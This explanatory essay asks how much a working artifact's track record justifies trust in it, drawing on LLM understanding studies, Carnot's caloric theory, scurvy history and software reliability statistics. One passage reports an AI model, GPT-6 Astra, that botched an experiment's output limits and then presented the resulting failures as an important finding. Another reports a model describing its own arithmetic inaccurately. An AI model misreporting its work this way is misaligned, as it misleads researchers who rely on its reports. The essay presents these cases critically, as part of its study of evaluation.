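| All seven | | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The table covers only concepts the model had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1, so they report it as 0.55.

They also asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether the examples it had written fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a January 2025 model that works through a problem before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. More consistent models were not necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes in writing and editing, but contradicted itself almost as often as GPT-4o.

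The study's main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They assumed that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. They accept that one correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding. When they also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but these examples cannot replace a human error rate.

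Some of the errors may have had causes other than a poor grasp of the concepts. Language models process chunks of text rather than sounds, so a model could have the concept of rhyme and still be bad at finding one. The psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias a post shows. Even so, the models' definitions were a poor guide to how well they could use the concepts.

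### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, tested whether a network that predicts something well has learned the law behind it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also covered problems that Kepler's rules did not, such as the force on a planet:

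F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved.

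They then gave the network a little extra training on the forces acting on planets. If it had learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found that F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense, best fitted the predictions for one sample of solar systems. For four other samples it found four other wrong formulas. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

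That comparison favoured the simple method, because a planet's mass cannot be inferred from its path. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit if the sun is much heavier than both. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two force measurements from each test system, so that it only had to work out how force changes with distance. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and got much the same result.

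They ran a smaller test on three language models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten of the force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model that understood gravity might still not have recognised the problem.

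Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training. When they gave their network only the last two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly. With 100 positions, they could instead read the dimensions of the ellipse.

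The network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, also made better predictions, so someone choosing between the two by track record alone would have picked it. Liu and colleagues had also given the other network a large hint, since Newton's laws need only two successive positions to determine the next. Their evidence shows that the force was present inside that network, but not that the network would use it on a new task.

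### Boards inside networks that play games

The best evidence that networks can build a model of their subject comes from board games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. They then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on about 1.7 percent of squares.

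Li's team also altered the network's activity so that a disc on its internal board changed colour. The network's next moves then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that position. So the network was using the internal board to choose its moves. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar internal board in a network trained on chess games.

Vafa and colleagues think the board a network keeps internally may be incomplete. They trained five kinds of network on Othello, and each network's top-ranked move was legal at least 99 percent of the time. When they trained one network further to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It seemed to have kept only as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

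Some of their own results are more favorable to the networks. They trained a network of the type used in language models to identify which player had more discs. It was right 96 percent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75 percent if it had not. So what it had learned from the moves helped with a different question about the board, even if it was incomplete.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

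The Anthropic team that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from late 2024, also looked at how it added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the answer, at roughly 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

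The explanation described a correct way to add, but not the way the model had added. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add separately during training. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence about its mechanism. People can also be wrong about their own reasoning. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the stockings on the right of a display, then said they had chosen them for their quality.

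None of this shows that the model failed to understand addition. The components for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when it had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so it had more than a stored answer to one sum. But anyone who wants to know whether it will add correctly in a new situation should test it or look inside it rather than rely on its explanation.

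### The models of 2026

The language models in these studies date from May 2024 to May 2025, and newer ones do far better at unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover by playing. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra played more efficiently than the human standard on 96 percent of levels. MindStudio reports that the foundation does not treat a full score as proof of general intelligence.

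AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for years. An OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, when the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) describes a system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved a conjecture from 2008 in three days.

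The systems could not have memorized these proofs, because nobody had found them before. Luck does not explain them either. If each of 100 steps offered ten plausible moves and only one worked, a blind search would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences to try. A proof checker makes the search easier by checking each step as it is made, but a correct step may still not help complete the proof. A system that finds such a proof must be good at judging which intermediate results are worth proving, and that is much of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

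AI systems have performed worse on less clearly defined work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limits too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. A researcher who asked what would have happened with a higher limit would have spotted the mistake.

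In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on Epoch's test of real work, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Success on one kind of test can therefore be a poor guide to performance on another. Falling short of a professional standard does not show a lack of understanding, however, since many new employees would fall short too. Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) thinks that the remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts, so the error rates from 2025 are probably a poor guide to the best current models.

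### Tests that can tell the difference

Around 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering sums by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions without knowing the answers, Hans usually failed. He had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number of taps. Pfungst's test revealed this shortcut because it required a questioner who knew the answer, which arithmetic does not.

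Researchers can test a language model's understanding by altering problems it can already solve. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, lost more than 17 percentage points of accuracy. A model that understood the problems should have ignored the remarks, though a hurried student might make the same mistake.

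New tasks are a harder test. Altered sums can show that a model has learned a method and not just a set of answers, but researchers needed a different kind of question, about force, to show that Vafa's network had not learned Newton's law. Such tests need to be new, because developers may train later models on published ones. When a model fails, researchers also need to check, as Vafa's team did, that the examples contained enough information for a system that did understand to succeed.

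Looking inside a system can show why it passed a test. A probe shows only that some information is present, so researchers also have to change that information and see whether the output changes as predicted. Li's team did this with the Othello board. But inspection is slow and covers only part of what a large model does, so for most purposes people will have to rely on well-chosen tasks. For example, before letting a model run experiments unsupervised, a laboratory could give it several experiments with a deliberate fault in the set-up and count how often it reports the fault.

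## When something works, is the accepted explanation probably true?

Anaesthetics and batch normalization both worked well while the accepted explanations of why they worked were probably wrong. People who rely on something usually have an explanation of it, and they tend to trust the explanation because the thing works. Philosophers have long argued about a broader version of this inference, from the success of a scientific theory to its truth.

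### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that science could succeed as it does only by a miracle if realism were false. Realism is the view that the best scientific theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can see. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives the example of quantum electrodynamics, which describes how light and matter interact. The theory predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. If there were nothing like electrons, such accuracy would be an astonishing coincidence.

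The argument only partly applies to artifacts. A smith could make good blades while holding any theory of steel or none, so his blades are little evidence for his theory. An explanation gains more support when someone uses it to make a new prediction that turns out to be right, as when metallurgists used Merica's theory to find new alloys. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, many realists likewise limit their claim to theories that have made successful new predictions.

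Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories is no surprise, because scientists have discarded the ones that failed. He compared theories to animal species, which die out if they can't cope with their enemies. This explains why the theories in textbooks are successful, but not what makes any particular theory succeed, just as auditions explain why an orchestra's violinists all play well without showing how any of them does it.

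Selection also gives no reason to expect further success. If 1,000 people each guessed the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one would get all ten right, and that person's eleventh guess would still have only an even chance of being right. Van Fraassen can answer that the surviving theories have captured real patterns in what people observe, and that they can do so without being right about the hidden causes, as the rule linking anaesthetics to olive oil did.

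### Successful theories that were false

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used history against the no-miracles argument. He listed a dozen theories that had been successful although their central entities do not exist, including the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat and the theory that light travels through an ether, a substance filling all of space. He guessed that such theories outnumbered highly successful ones whose central entities do exist by six to one. Success could also come late, as with the theory that continents move, which had a poor record for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version.

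Laudan chose his examples rather than sampling them at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how Moti Mizrahi instead drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124. Scientists still accepted 72 percent of them, had abandoned 15 percent and were debating the rest. But an accepted theory can be false, and a similar sample drawn in 1820 would have counted caloric among the accepted theories.

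The ether is a harder case for realists, because the theory that used it made a striking new prediction. In 1818 Siméon Poisson calculated that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answer that a success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. Physicists have kept many of Fresnel's equations but dropped the ether. To tell the parts apart, Peter Vickers proposes that a claim deserves no credit for a prediction if the claim contributed only by implying a weaker one that would have been enough to make the prediction.

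Kyle Stanford objects that realists identify the parts of a past theory that made it succeed only with hindsight, by looking for whatever modern science has kept. Psillos replies that a person can examine a successful calculation and see which parts of the theory it needed before anyone has a replacement for the theory. The dispute matters to people who rely on an artifact, because they have only today's explanation and need to know which parts of it to trust.

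### How common are true theories?

Colin Howson raised a separate objection, which Magnus and Callender extended. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a successful theory is true depends partly on how common true theories were among the candidates, called the base rate. Suppose every true theory succeeds and 5 percent of false ones do:

| True theories among 1,000 candidates | True and successful | False and successful | Chance that a successful theory is true |
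|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Success is equally good evidence in every row, since a true theory is always 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one. To conclude that a successful theory is probably true, a realist also needs the number in the first column. Magnus and Callender argue that nobody can count the candidates fairly. If realists had independent grounds for thinking that many theories were true, they would not need the no-miracles argument, and if they assume it, they beg the question. The lack of this number also weakens Laudan's case. Even if success was a good sign of truth, most successful past theories could have been false because true theories were rare.

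Devitt (2019), in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, replies that the argument supports only a restricted group of current theories. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann try to estimate the base rate from a field's record of success. Suppose 40 of 100 theories tested in a field succeed. If false theories succeed at most 5 percent of the time, then at most about 5 of the 40 should be false and at least 35 true. Florian Boge doubts that such a record is much evidence about a new theory. He points out that a few fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece would have been no reason to trust a new one.

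Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends Dawid and Hartmann against Boge, but accepts that it is hard to say what counts as a theory or a success, and that a field may have tested too few theories for a reliable estimate. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the assumption that false theories seldom succeed, which Laudan used his examples to question.

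Magnus and Callender prefer to judge each theory on its own evidence. This is also more useful for someone with a working device or remedy, who needs to assess one explanation rather than science in general.

### The steam engine and the theory of caloric

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the space the steam had left. In the 1760s James Watt realised that the engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after each spray. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which cut fuel use by more than half.

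Engineers understood some causes of waste, but they did not know how far they could improve the steam engine, or whether air or alcohol vapour would work better in it than steam. Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, took up these questions in a short book in 1824, when steam engines had been running for 112 years. He complained that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance".

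Carnot reasoned from the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. He thought caloric drove an engine by passing from the hot furnace to the cold condenser, as water drives a mill by falling, and that none of it was used up. He was wrong, but *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'* (2025) points out that engines of the time were less than 5 percent efficient, so measurements could not show that less heat came out than went in.

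He imagined an ideal engine in which heat never flows directly between bodies at different temperatures, since such a flow does no work. This engine could run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose, in modern units, that when running forwards it takes 100 joules of heat from the furnace and does 20 joules of work. Suppose someone claims to have an engine that does 25 joules of work with the same heat. Twenty of those joules could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all 100 joules of heat to the furnace, leaving 5 joules of work. The two engines could repeat this for ever.

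Carnot considered it impossible to get unlimited work from nothing, so he concluded that no engine could be more efficient than the ideal one. It also followed that all ideal engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or alcohol.

In the 1840s James Joule showed that heat and work can be converted into each other at a fixed rate. An engine therefore uses up some of its heat, and Carnot's proof no longer holds as he gave it. In the example, the ideal engine delivers 80 joules to the cold body and the supposedly better one delivers 75. When the two run together, they take 5 joules of heat from the cold body and turn it into work. This creates no energy, so there must be another reason why it cannot happen.

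*Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* describes how Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, each restored Carnot's result with an assumption, in 1850 and 1851. Clausius assumed that no machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one with no other effect. Kelvin's version was that no machine can do work just by cooling the coldest thing around it.

Carnot's result thus depended on being able to run the ideal engine backwards and on the ban on perpetual motion. He also used the false premise that heat is conserved, but only in a way that is excusable under Vickers's test. If an engine cannot use up heat, it cannot run on heat from the cold body alone. Together with the ban on perpetual motion, the false premise therefore implied Kelvin's principle, which is true and was all the proof needed. The proof did not need the further belief that heat is a material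 fluid.

Even so, anyone in 1824 would have found it hard to pick out Kelvin's principle as the part to keep, which supports Kyle Stanford's objection. Carnot did suspect something was wrong. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013) quotes his remark that the principles behind the theory of heat needed "the most careful examination", and his private notes, published in 1878, show that he came to doubt that heat is conserved. Philosophers still disagree about the caloric theory as a whole. Psillos holds that its successes did not depend on heat being a substance, while Hasok Chang thinks beliefs about the fluid were central to them. Cañas tries to settle part of the dispute by examining how firmly two leading chemists, Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier, were committed to the idea.

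Carnot could not calculate the limit for a large difference in temperature. The modern formula is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T꜀/Tₕ

where Tₕ and T꜀ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvins, or degrees Celsius plus 273. An engine running between 100 and 20 °C can turn at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent, of its heat into work.

Carnot's false premise, that an engine passes on all its heat, would have caused trouble here. Over a tiny drop in temperature ΔT, an ideal engine turns a fraction ΔT/T of its heat into work. A larger drop can be treated as a chain of such engines, each running on the heat that the previous one passes down. If each engine uses up the heat it turns into work, the chain gives the modern formula. If each passes on all its heat, the fractions add up to ln(Tₕ/T꜀), the natural logarithm of the temperature ratio.

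| Hot side | Cold side | True limit | Limit if heat were conserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 20 °C | 21% | 24% |
| 600 °C | 30 °C | 65% | 106% |

The second row is typical of a modern coal-fired power station, which according to the caloric theory could produce more energy than it took in. The two limits in the first row differ by only 3 percentage points, and both were far above what any engine of Carnot's day achieved. The false premise therefore made little difference under the conditions in which people could have tested it.

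### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy makes the gums bleed and old wounds reopen, and it killed great numbers of sailors on long voyages. In May 1747 James Lind, surgeon of the British warship Salisbury, chose twelve sailors whose cases were as similar as he could find. He gave them the same basic diet and divided them into pairs. One pair received two oranges and a lemon each day. The other pairs each received cider, vinegar, diluted sulphuric acid, seawater, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients.

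The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered well enough to nurse the rest. The men on cider improved a little, and the others hardly at all. With only two men in each group, luck could have played a part. If the treatments had made no difference, the chance of the two best recoveries falling in the same pair was 1 in 11, and in the fruit pair 1 in 66.

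Lind had good evidence that citrus worked against scurvy. He also had some evidence that acidity alone was probably not the cure, since vinegar and sulphuric acid had done little. But he did not draw this conclusion firmly. In his *Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), he put much of the blame for the disease on damp air, which he thought blocked perspiration. He also recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours until it thickened, which destroys much of its vitamin C.

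In 1795, the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to supply the fleet with lemon juice. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted more than 1,400 sailors with scurvy in 1780 and hardly any by 1806. Many doctors still thought the juice worked because of its acid. In the 1860s, the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Supply and trade were reasons for the change, and the acid theory made it look safe because lime juice is about as acidic as lemon juice.

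The change attracted little notice at first, partly because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors got fresh food more often. In 1875 George Nares led two ships to the Arctic with about 120 men, and roughly half of them developed scurvy. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out sledging parties without lime juice. But the men had been drinking it on board all winter, and some fell ill within weeks of setting out. Scurvy usually takes two or three months to develop in a well-nourished person, so the winter ration had probably given them little protection.

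Doctors then began to doubt the cure itself. Some explorers stayed healthy on fresh bear or seal meat without juice, while others took lime juice with preserved meat and became ill. A popular theory at the end of the century was that poisons in badly preserved meat caused scurvy. The theory fitted these observations because fresh meat does prevent scurvy, but it led people to look for tainted tins instead of asking what their food lacked.

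In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced scurvy in guinea pigs by feeding them grain, and cured it with fresh foods. Their choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs, like people but unlike most mammals, cannot make vitamin C. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London compared lemon and lime juice in animal tests. Fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was almost useless.

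By 1932 chemists had identified the substance as vitamin C, or ascorbic acid. The body needs it to make stable collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and scars together, which explains why old wounds reopened. Although vitamin C is an acid, other acids cannot replace it in the body.

About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day prevents scurvy. Modern food tables give about 39 milligrams per 100 grams of lemon juice, so a daily ounce of fresh juice supplied about 11 milligrams, just enough. If lime juice had a quarter as much, as Chick found, an ounce would have supplied less than 3. Current tables show a much smaller difference, with about 30 milligrams per 100 grams of lime juice. Varieties differ, but handling was probably a large part of the problem, because air destroys vitamin C, especially when copper is present, and the juice was exposed to both during processing.

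Lemon juice would have prevented scurvy whichever of its ingredients was responsible. The healthy crews that seemed to support the acid theory for over sixty years were therefore no evidence for acid over anything else in the juice (the likelihood ratio was 1). Better evidence about the acid came from two sailors in 1747 who were given vinegar, which is also acidic, and stayed ill.

### What a correct explanation adds

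The Navy could have discovered the weakness of lime juice without knowing about vitamins, by giving lemon juice to some crews and lime juice to others on the same long voyage. It had little reason to run this test, because under the accepted explanation the switch from lemon to lime changed nothing important. With a correct explanation, people know which features they can change and which changes they need to test. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, a ship's doctor could replace lemons with potatoes or tablets, and would know not to boil the juice for hours.

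Carnot's theory gave engineers similar freedom in choosing the fluid in an engine, and directed their attention to its temperatures. He used it to explain the advantage of high-pressure steam, which is hotter. The theory also sets a limit on how much heat an engine can turn into work. The best coal-fired power stations convert about 45 percent, against a limit of about 65 percent, so there is some room for improvement. But a buyer can reject an engine advertised as 70 percent efficient between 600 and 30 °C without testing it. No record of past improvements could have justified that rejection, since a steady rise in efficiency looks much the same whether or not there is a limit ahead.

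When something fails, an explanation suggests what to check. Inspectors who thought acid prevented scurvy could measure the citric acid in a barrel of lime juice and pass it even if it had almost no vitamin C. With the right explanation, they would have measured the vitamin C. The wrong explanation also led investigators to focus on the sledging parties' lack of juice when they needed to test the juice on the ships.

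Explanations can also lead to new artifacts. Shapere (1998) argues in *Building on What We Have Learned* that the steam engine prompted the science of heat, and that engineers needed clearer ideas about heat to make some later improvements. His stronger example is electronic components that rely on quantum tunnelling, in which particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb over. He writes that before quantum mechanics, even the cleverest inventor could not have conceived of using tunnelling.

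## How much confidence can a track record give by itself?

Someone who has no explanation of how an artifact works, or doesn't trust the accepted one, can still judge its reliability from its track record. If the trials meet certain conditions, statisticians can calculate how much confidence that record justifies. Even a perfect record often justifies less confidence than people expect.

### The rule of three

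Suppose a machine passes n tests without a failure, and each test had the same chance p of ending in failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a perfect run would be very surprising, so the tester can rule out large values. By convention, she rules out any value that would give a perfect run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left, called the 95 percent upper bound, satisfies

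(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent after 1,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, there would be about 300 failures in 100,000 uses. Similarly, a drug trial with no deaths among 3,000 patients rules out only death rates above about 1 in 1,000.

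The bound is only an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower. But passing every test does little to distinguish a good machine from a much better one. A machine that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, and one that fails once in 10 million is almost certain to pass them, so the likelihood ratio between the two is only 1.1. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, and a single failure raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

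### One failure in a billion hours

For something that runs continuously, the track record is counted in hours instead of tests. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years with one unit or 34 years with ten thousand. If those units carried passengers during the test, the passengers would be exposed to the risk before it had been measured.

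In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center say that designers of life-critical systems have usually asked for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for 10 billion hours on average before it failed. A tester could expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

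Programmers usually repair a program when it fails, so they might hope to predict its final reliability from how quickly it improves. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that such trends would continue indefinitely, then calculated how long it would take to find just the last bug that had to be fixed before the predicted failure rate was low enough. The times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years for the six programs in the experiment.

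Systems that seldom have to act need much less testing. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so to keep its chance of failure over ten hours to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input must be less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system received only one input a day and engineers could test ten inputs a second, the same calculation would give 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million. Butler and Finelli doubt that many systems are like this, because slow systems tend to do more work on each input and someone also has to check the answers.

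Many useful targets are also less strict. Showing that an emergency shutdown system works 9,999 times out of 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or three weeks of testing at one a minute. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. He accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case.

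For the strictest reliability targets, Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. Combining this evidence, they found, raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet those targets. Some programs could still be that reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

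### What the assessor believed beforehand

The rule of three uses nothing but the tests. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how probable she considers each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it as results come in. If she begins by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests the chance that the next m uses will also be clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

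After 1,000 clean tests, she should be 99.9 percent sure that the next use will succeed, but only about 50 percent sure of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure, and 1 percent sure of getting through the next 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for systems that run continuously. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t. Someone who has seen only 1,000 hours can give it an even chance of lasting a million only if they gave it nearly that chance beforehand.

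People who know how a thing works seldom start from such ignorance. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider what follows when an expert makes a claim about a failure rate but isn't certain of it. Let y be the failure rate the expert claims as a maximum, and x the probability that the claim is wrong. The most cautious assumption is that the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then

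x + y − xy

Suppose the expert is 99 percent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The formula gives about 1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong. Tests are good at reducing this part of the risk, because a system that failed every time would fail the first test. After 1,000 clean tests, the most dangerous remaining possibility is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is low enough to have escaped notice and still high enough to matter. The same cautious reasoning gives these results:

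| Expert's confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Highest chance of failure on the next use, before testing | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3,500 |

An assessor who initially considered every rate equally likely would put the chance at about 1 in 1,000 after the same tests. So an expert's claim adds some confidence even if it has only an even chance of being right, and a well-founded claim adds a great deal.

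Knowing which row applies is difficult. Knowledge of the mechanism can support a high figure, as it did when Thompson and Layzell ruled out slow-building faults in the evolved circuit. But that knowledge has to cover how a thing could fail as well as how it works. Vane's account of aspirin was correct about the stomach but of little help in predicting heart attacks. The expert also cannot base her confidence on the 1,000 tests, or she will count them twice.

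Her confidence should also be checked against a track record. If explanations that experts are 99 percent sure of turn out to be wrong one time in ten, she should use the 90 percent row. The developers of the cancer drugs that Lin's team examined were presumably sure of their drugs' targets, but the drugs turned out to work without them. Someone has to find the right figure by checking how often explanations of similar quality have survived a serious test.

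### When the trials are not what the formula assumes

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Suppose a laboratory tests a delivery robot 1,000 times by running it 20 times on each of 50 routes. If each route gives the same result every time, the laboratory has only 50 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6 percent of routes, rather than the 0.3 percent it would get by counting all 1,000 runs.

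The conditions of use also have to resemble those of the tests. This was the assumption that failed with Bessemer's iron and the Liberty ships. How much harm distribution shift can do depends on how different the mix of situations is. If no kind of situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in testing

After 1,000 clean tests, a tester who can justify a k of 10 can therefore still claim a failure rate below 3 percent. If a situation never came up in testing, k is infinite and the tests set no limit on the failures it could cause. The tester also has to decide what counts as one kind of situation, a version of what philosophers call the generality problem.

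In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Part of its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so a number in the program became too large for the space the programmers had set aside for it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same program and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

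A track record also belongs to a particular version of a thing. Machines change as their parts wear out, and software changes when its makers update it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a new file of rules for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The new rules made the program read a 21st item of data when it had been given only 20. Earlier files had passed their tests and worked in use because none of them had needed the 21st item.

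The crash was so large because all the computers ran the same program, as the Ariane's two did. Shared faults can also make a track record look much better than it is. Imagine 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day and the owner soon learns the rate. If they share a fault that stops all of them on the same day, the owner has a 69 percent chance of seeing no failures in ten years. If he then counts 36.5 million successful robot-days, he will put the upper bound on the daily failure rate at about 1 in 12 million. He should count 3,650 days, which gives about 1 in 1,200.

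Engineers have tried to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write different programs for the same job and using the majority output. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli point out that this calculation depends on independence. At one run a second, it gives a system failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, but without independence the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

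In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program, all written from the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, failing on average on 7 inputs in 10,000. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. People who write programs separately can still find the same parts of a problem hard and make mistakes there.

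The experiment could detect the overlap only because the programs failed fairly often. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. She might then conclude that they fail independently and claim a reliability several hundred times better than the true one.

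### Cars that recognised the emissions test

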